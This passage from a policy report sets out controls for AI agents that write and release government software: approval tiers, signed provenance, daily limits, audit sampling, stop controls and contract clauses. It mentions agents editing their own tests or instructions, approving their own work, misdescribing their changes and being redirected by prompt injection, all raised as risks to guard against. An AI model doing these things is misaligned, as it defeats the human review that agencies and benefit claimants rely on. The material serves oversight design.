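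### Who would answer for the invented change

The texts give different answers about the change to the income limit. The last column covers responsibility within government and its suppliers.

| Text | Must a person read the change? | Would an agent's approval be enough? | Who is answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's CM-3 | No, though the agency must review it | Not expressly ruled out | The agency |
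| NIST's dual authorisation, where adopted | Two people must be able to judge it | No | The agency and the two people |
| FedRAMP, if the change is routine or not significant | No | FedRAMP requires no named approver | The provider |
| OMB's rules for high-impact AI | No, they govern the use of the agent | Not addressed | The official who accepted the risk |
| GSA's contract clause, where it applies | No | Not addressed | The main contractor, for complying with the clause |
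| Joint security guidance | A person must approve it | No, if the stakes are high | Whoever the organisation has named |

None of these texts makes the agent answerable. To the claimant, the agency refused the claim and has to defend the refusal on appeal, whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code. A contract can specify who pays for the repair, but the agency still owes the claimant a correct decision.

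It is harder to say who is accountable inside the agency. The official who accepted the risk of using the agent never considered this income limit. The engineer who set it up gave it a task, and the change board may have classed rate changes as routine years ago. All three could truthfully say that they didn't decide to apply the new limit to June claims. The joint guidance describes a similar problem when several agents share a task and nobody can tell which one caused an error. It recommends clearly assigning responsibility for errors and defining legal accountability in the organisation's policies. That would let the claimant's lawyer identify who is responsible, but it might not explain the error.

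### A fault that nobody has to report

If a caseworker notices the missing date five weeks after the change, the agency should correct the claims, but probably no one has to report the fault to an outside body or to other agencies that use the same software.

Under GSA's clause, a contractor must report a security incident that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data within 72 hours of discovering it, and then give daily updates. It must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. A wrong income limit falls under neither requirement unless "integrity" includes correct data that the software has processed wrongly, and security staff don't usually use the word that way.

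GSA's March draft relied on the definition of an incident in federal security law. That definition covers violations of law as well as unauthorised threats to information, and a lawyer could argue that refusing people a benefit they are entitled to is such a violation. An agency's incident team would probably still treat the fault as a software bug. The changes FedRAMP proposed in April to its own reporting rules also concern security incidents. They would replace a uniform one-hour deadline with deadlines that depend on a service's certification level and the incident's impact, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures* (2026).

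So this gap remains, though a broad reading of the law might cover some faults. It matters most when agencies share software. If a contractor runs the same eligibility program for six agencies and one finds an error, the other five might never reopen the claims they wrongly refused in June.

Reporting deadlines also start only at discovery, which limits how much they can reduce delay. In the Australian Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to discover the intrusion, so a 72-hour rule would have cut the delay only from 84 days to 57.

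### The view that the rules are enough

An opponent of new rules can accept most of this and still argue that agencies already have all the powers they need. Under CM-3, an agency can put every eligibility rule under change control and require a named official to approve each change. It can also adopt dual authorisation now. Its contracting officers can extend GSA's clause to a contractor's own tools, and its AI officials can classify an agent that deploys changes as high impact. A new rule written for agents might also become outdated quickly, whereas a duty to control changes applies whether a person or an agent makes them.

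Federal agencies' record on accessibility supports the view that the real problem is enforcement. Section 508 is clear and has been in force for many years, yet some agencies left problems unfixed even after auditors had reported them. Another rule would probably have made little difference to those agencies. Agencies may also be slow to learn from one another about AI agents. GAO recommended that four large agencies, including GSA, require officials to collect lessons systematically from their AI purchases, and all four agreed. These audits are indirect evidence, since neither examined how agencies control software changes.

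The argument is more persuasive about powers than about audits. If 2 per cent of a year's changes to a benefits system had no recorded approval, an auditor who sampled 45 changes would have a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, and enforcement would work as its supporters hope. But if the agency's procedure lets a second AI agent approve changes, all 45 will have a review, an approval and a passed test on file. An auditor who checked only that the agency had followed its procedure would report no failures, although no person had read any of the 45 changes. Stricter enforcement would help only after the agency changed the procedure to require a human reader.

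## What a public body should require before an agent may change its software

An agency that requires human review of software changes still has to know which agent made each change, find the faults that reviewers miss, and remedy the harm those faults cause people.

Published advice is much better on the first of these than on the last. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners goes into detail about accounts, permissions and logs, but it gives no sample size for audits and doesn't discuss correcting decisions about people. NIST plans versions of its security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. In late October 2026 it still listed neither as published, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. ("Super intelligence" is the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.)

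In the table, "published" means official guidance, an industry standard or a named expert already recommends the requirement. "Inferred" means the requirement follows from past failures or arithmetic.

| Requirement | How to test it | Main cost | Who would accept it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named owner and a separate account for each agent | Pick ten changes and ask who or what made each one | A few hours of setup | All three positions | Published |
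| No power to approve its own work or edit its tests, rules or logs | Attempt each of these from the agent's account | People must merge new tests | All three, with some resistance over tests | Partly published |
| A signed record of every change | Try to release a change that has no record | Setup and slower builds | All three | Published |
| Approval by tier | Submit a new rate labelled as a spelling correction | Readers' time | The middle position; the others would each alter a tier | Partly published |
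| A daily limit on changes | Queue one change too many | Delays on busy days | Strict and middle | Partly published |
| A daily summary that a person acknowledges | Leave it unacknowledged and see whether the agent stops | About ten minutes a day | Strict and middle | Inferred |
| Authority that lapses unless a person renews it | Let it lapse on a quiet day | An hour or two each quarter | All three | Inferred |
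| Logs held by another team | Ask that team to reconstruct one change | Storage and some staff time | All three | Partly published |
| A random sample of unread changes | Plant faults and count how many the reader finds | Reading time | Middle and full autonomy; strict supporters would read everything | Inferred |
| Rehearsed rollback | Restore a copy of the service against the clock | Half a day each quarter | All three | Partly published |
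| A stop control | Have staff on duty use it without warning | A short interruption | All three | Published |
| Correction for people harmed | List everyone a chosen version decided about | Caseworkers' time and data storage | All three | Inferred |
| Contract clauses on agents | Ask the supplier for last week's logs | Higher bids, or fewer of them | All three, though suppliers may object | Partly published |

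A public body that can meet only a few of these requirements at first should start with separate accounts, restricted permissions and the stop control. They are cheap, and the others are hard to enforce without them.

### Knowing which agent made a change

Giving each agent its own account avoids the confusion that arose in GOV.UK's trial of automatic merging, where a script's approvals looked like a developer's. The joint guidance recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic keys, keeping a register of approved agents and refusing access to any agent that isn't on it. Staff should regularly compare the register with the accounts in use, because an agent set up for a trial may still be running a year later.

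The agent's credentials should expire after each job. The system should also check permissions every time the agent acts, not just when it starts. Otherwise an agent that started on Monday could keep using access that somebody withdrew on Tuesday.

Each agent also needs an owner, who should be a person rather than a team. The owner doesn't have to read every change but must know what the agent is allowed to do and be able to stop it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking agents to specific users so that somebody remains accountable. The paper, a NIST draft, covers agents that deploy software as a possible use, but it consists mostly of questions. NIST was still collecting comments in November 2026, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, so a public body can't wait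 for the finished guide.

An agent should be able to propose tests, since new features need them, as long as a person merges them and the agent can't change the main set of test households. The agent's instruction file, such as AGENTS.md at USWDS, needs the same protection. Otherwise, the agent could delete its instruction not to change the rates folder. TODO Group (2026) describes OpenFab, a tool that keeps the agent's instructions under version control so people can review them like any other code. OpenFab can also require a set number of approvals before a merge, which prevents the agent from merging its own work.

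### A signed record of each change

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry specification for protecting software against tampering. Its central idea is provenance, meaning verifiable information about where, when and how a piece of software was produced. Version 1.2 extended the specification to the writing and reviewing of code (SLSA, 2025).

Suppose an agent corrects the benefit threshold from £16,190 to £16,910. When the change merges, the code-hosting service records the time, the agent's account, the people who approved the change and the checks that were in force. It attaches a fingerprint, a long number calculated from the files, and signs the record with a key that the agent doesn't have. If anyone later alters even one digit of the code, the code will no longer match the fingerprint.

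A second record covers the build, the step that turns source code into a program ready to install. According to VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations*, it identifies the source, the outside libraries, the build machine and the particular run. The release system then checks both records and blocks the installation of anything that doesn't match. The SolarWinds attackers had broken into the build system, so they might have been able to forge this second record. SLSA's higher build levels make forgery harder by protecting that system.

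SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels for source code:

- **Level 1** requires a version control system, which keeps every past state of the code.
- **Level 2** adds a tamper-resistant record of who made each change, when, and under which controls.
- **Level 3** requires the organisation to enforce its own rules continuously. If an administrator switches off a rule for ten minutes, the organisation can claim continuous enforcement only from the next change made after the rule is back on.
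- **Level 4** requires two trusted persons to agree to every change, and the specification defines a trusted person as a human.

Two agents approving each other's work would therefore fail level 4. However, an organisation may permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot, if nobody can "unilaterally" influence its identity or codebase. A company could claim this exemption for an AI agent whose code no single person can alter. Prompt injection can change what an agent does without touching its code, so an agent that reads support tickets or web pages shouldn't be exempt. A permanent exemption is also a bad idea for any agent whose model will change.

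A record should also show which model wrote the change. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* quotes the rules of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The rules call for a label giving the agent's name and the model version, and allow only humans to give the formal sign-off. If a model is found to misread start dates, a department can use these labels to find every change that model made.

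Like any signature, provenance can't show that a number is right. OWASP's *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a set of conference slides, lists flaws in a program's logic among the problems that SLSA doesn't solve by itself. It also warns that the extra checks take time, which developers who constantly rebuild their software will resent.

### Deciding who has to read it

The tiers below combine the joint guidance's criteria for risky actions with the evidence on what reviewers and tests tend to miss.

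| Tier | Typical changes | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks suffice | Spelling on help pages; small library updates that don't affect logins or payments | The tests pass and past claims give the same results |
| One person must read it | Page layouts, internal reports, new optional questions on a form | The reader is someone other than the person who gave the agent the task |
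| Two people must read it | Eligibility rules, rates, payments, deadlines, logins, access to records, data sent to other bodies | One reader understands the code and the other understands the regulations or, for logins, security |
| The agent may not make it | The sorting rules, protected tests, logs, backups, and the agent's own permissions and instructions | A person makes the change and another reads it |

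As in the middle position, a program outside the agent's control assigns each change to a tier. If a change falls into two tiers, the higher one applies. A change to a file that has no tier needs two readers until someone assigns the file to one.

The second tier is stricter than the joint guidance, which accepts approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate. It requires one reading per change, which most teams can probably manage if the first tier handles most changes.

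Two SLSA rules about reviews are worth adopting for every tier that needs a reader. The first is that an approval covers only the version the reader reviewed, so if the agent later changes even one line, somebody has to review the new version. This matters more with agents than with people because an agent may respond to a failed test by editing the code again within seconds. The second is that an approval applies only to the setting it was given for, so a change approved for a test site still needs approval for the live one.

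Strict supporters of human approval would abolish the first tier, or keep it only for security updates when no reader is available. Supporters of full autonomy would replace the two readers with tests that the agent can't see. The two-reader tier is easier to defend than the first because it covers errors that ordinary tests often miss and rollback can't fully undo, whereas the first tier is only as safe as the program that sorts the changes.

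### Limits on an agent nobody is watching

A daily limit controls how much an agent can do before anyone looks. Suppose an agent may release ten changes a day, and its permission to release is suspended if nobody has acknowledged the previous day's summary by noon. Even if everyone ignores the summaries, the agent can release at most 20 changes before it stops. Without a limit, an agent stuck in a loop might release hundreds overnight. The limit has to cover the size of changes as well as their number, or the agent could put a month's work into one pull request. The joint guidance makes the related recommendation to interrupt agents' long-running tasks.

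A program should write the summary from the logs, since agents sometimes misdescribe their own changes. The summary should be short and in ordinary language, such as "Income threshold for couples changed from £16,910 to £16,190", so that a benefits manager can spot a problem. Requiring a response avoids the problem with Knight Capital's emails, but people may start to click "acknowledge" without reading. Once a month, somebody should add an invented entry that ought to alarm the reader and check whether they ask about it.

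A public body can set an expiry date on an agent's overall permission to merge and release changes, so that a forgotten agent does not keep its authority indefinitely. The joint guidance recommends expiry dates when one agent delegates authority to another. Here, the agent's owner would have to renew the permission every 90 days, after checking how many changes people reversed, the results of the sample and whether the supplier has changed the model. If the owner left and nobody took over, the agent would lose its authority after 45 days on average and 90 at most.

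When the authority lapses, the agent should go back to proposing changes for people to merge. Cutting it off completely could hold up security updates because the person who renews the authority was on holiday. A reminder two weeks before the authority expires would prevent most accidental lapses.

A public body should keep the logs out of the agent's reach, as the joint guidance recommends, and give them to a team that doesn't run the agent, because staff responsible for a bad change may also be tempted to alter the record. The second team should be able to work out from the logs alone what the agent changed on a given day, who instructed it and who approved the change. If it can't, the logs are incomplete. The public body should check this before the logs are needed for a legal claim.

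### How many unread changes to sample

A sample shows how often the automatic tier lets faults through. Suppose 2 per cent of the changes in it are faulty. The chance that one randomly chosen change is sound is 0.98, and the chance that two are both sound is 0.98 × 0.98. For *n* changes it is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95 per cent chance of meeting at least one fault, the reader needs enough changes to bring that figure down to 0.05. Solving for *n* gives:

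n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − fault rate)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With a confidence of 0.95 and a fault rate of 0.02, the formula gives 148.3, so somebody has to read 149 changes. The number rises quickly as faults become rarer or the reader misses more of them.

| Share of changes that are faulty | Changes to read if the reader recognises every fault | Changes to read if the reader recognises half |
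|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

The formula assumes that the changes are chosen at random and that the reader recognises every fault in them. If the contractor chooses which changes to show, it may leave out the embarrassing ones, so a program that neither the agent nor the contractor controls should choose the sample. The evidence on reviewers suggests that the assumption about the reader is less realistic, so the public body should plant some known faults to measure how many the reader finds. If the reader finds six out of ten, a body looking for a 2 per cent fault rate should read about 249 changes instead of 149.

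Finding no faults in 149 changes means only that the fault rate is probably below 2 per cent, which could still be too high. If an agent makes 10,000 routine changes a year, a rate of 1 per cent would put 100 faults into the live system.

At the £20 a review assumed earlier, reading 149 changes costs £2,980, whether the agent made 2,000 changes or 200,000. Sampling is therefore harder for a small department to afford than for a large one. Small bodies can read somewhat fewer changes, because the formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the total and overstates the number needed when it is not. If an agent makes 336 unread changes in a year and seven are faulty, reading 116 of them is enough.

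### Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

In his commentary in Route Fifty, Shark recommends a "real kill switch" that staff have tested before they need it. If merging triggers deployment, the switch must hold the release queue as well as disable the agent's account, because changes the agent has just merged will otherwise still reach production. The best test is to ask whoever is on duty to use the switch, without warning, and to check whether anything reaches the public afterwards. The switch should belong to the public body. If only the contractor can stop the agent, a fault on a Saturday may last until the contractor responds.

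Rollback needs similar practice, as the confusion at Knight and Railway showed. Once a quarter, someone who didn't build the service should restore an earlier version and a recent backup on a separate copy of it, using only the written instructions. They should time the restore and check that the latest records are there.

Neither Shark nor the joint guidance covers the people who have already had a wrong decision. To find them, a benefits system has to store with each decision the version of the software that made it and the information the claimant gave. The change records then show when the faulty version was live. If that was six weeks and the department decides 1,000 claims a week, it can run all 6,000 through the corrected software overnight. If 120 results differ and each takes a caseworker 15 minutes to check, the checks take 30 hours of staff time.

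The department should then write to those people and pay what it owes them without waiting for an appeal. The law may limit what the department can do for people who were overpaid, but the department should at least tell them that the mistake was its own. To reach people whom a public calculator misled, the department would have to publish a notice and ask advice charities to share it.

Storing claimants' information for this purpose costs money and reduces their privacy, so the department probably shouldn't keep it much past the deadline for claimants to appeal.

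### What to put in the contract

A supplier's own use of agents is the hardest thing for a public body to see, and copying GSA's final clause wouldn't reveal it. The March draft is a better template because it would have required contractors to disclose such tools. According to the consultancy Winvale, it would also have required them to give 30 days' notice before changing their AI service provider. A public body should ask for the same notice before an agent's AI model changes, since the agent then needs a new track record.

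The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, reasonably objected that GSA hadn't defined "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" and that agencies could lose access to innovation and become less secure. A clause can avoid the definition problem by describing what the tool does, for example "any automated tool that can write, merge or release a change to the customer's software". Some suppliers may still charge more or decline to bid. A small city has little bargaining power alone, but several cities could agree on the same wording.

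The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) called the draft's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents "aggressive". Seventy-two hours is short for a full explanation but reasonable for a first warning. The contract should apply the deadline to wrong results that affect people's money or rights, as well as to security incidents. Since the deadline doesn't help the supplier find incidents sooner, the contract should also require the supplier to examine its agent's logs every week.

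The contract should let the public body copy the agent's logs at any time and keep the copies after the contract ends. SLSA suggests requiring suppliers to follow its specification or to have an independent auditor certify that they do. Certification would cost more but would suit a body with no staff who can check the records.

### A city with two IT staff

Suppose a small city has two IT staff and a contractor that maintains its website, permit forms and local tax discount calculator. The contractor wants its agent to release routine changes without anyone reading them. Of the 40 changes the agent makes each month, 28 belong in the automatic tier, eight need one reader and four need two.

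The 12 changes that need a reader take the same time whatever the city decides about the 28 routine ones. If each change takes 20 minutes to read, reading the routine ones would add nine hours and 20 minutes a month. If the city let them through unread, it would still have to sample ten of them a month and acknowledge a summary every working day. At 20 minutes a sample and ten minutes a summary, that would take about six hours and 50 minutes. The city would save about two and a half hours a month but take on the risk of unread changes. If the routine changes took only five minutes each to read, reading them all would be quicker.

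The city should therefore turn the contractor down for now and have a person merge every change except small security updates from a library's own supplier. Those can go live once they have passed the tests and run for an hour on a copy of the site, because for them speed matters more than staff time. The answer would be different for a large department with ten times as many routine changes, where reading them all would take 93 hours a month, while reading a sample and a longer daily summary might take ten.

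Two people can share the remaining duties. One owns the agent and the other holds the stop control, and each can cover for the other. For changes to the tax discount, a finance officer checks the figures against the rules and one of the IT staff reads the code. The contractor's engineer can help explain a change but shouldn't count as one of the two readers. Since the city has no second IT team, a neighbouring city or the county could hold a copy of the logs. If both IT staff are away, the agent can keep proposing changes, but they wait until one of the staff returns.

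Shark recommends starting agents on read-only or advisory tasks and giving them more authority as their record improves. The city could follow this by reviewing its decision after a year, when it will have read about 480 of the agent's changes and will know how many were wrong. However good the record is, the city should not let an agent release any change to who qualifies for a discount, what residents owe, who can log in or who can see a resident's file. Nor should an agent release changes to emergency dispatch or election information, where even an hour's error could do serious harm. The agent can still draft all these changes for people to read.

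The city should also refuse to give the agent any credential that can delete or alter live records directly, however the contractor describes the task. It should keep agents away from any old system that has few tests and nobody on the staff understands, because nobody could tell from the automated checks or from reading the change whether it was safe.
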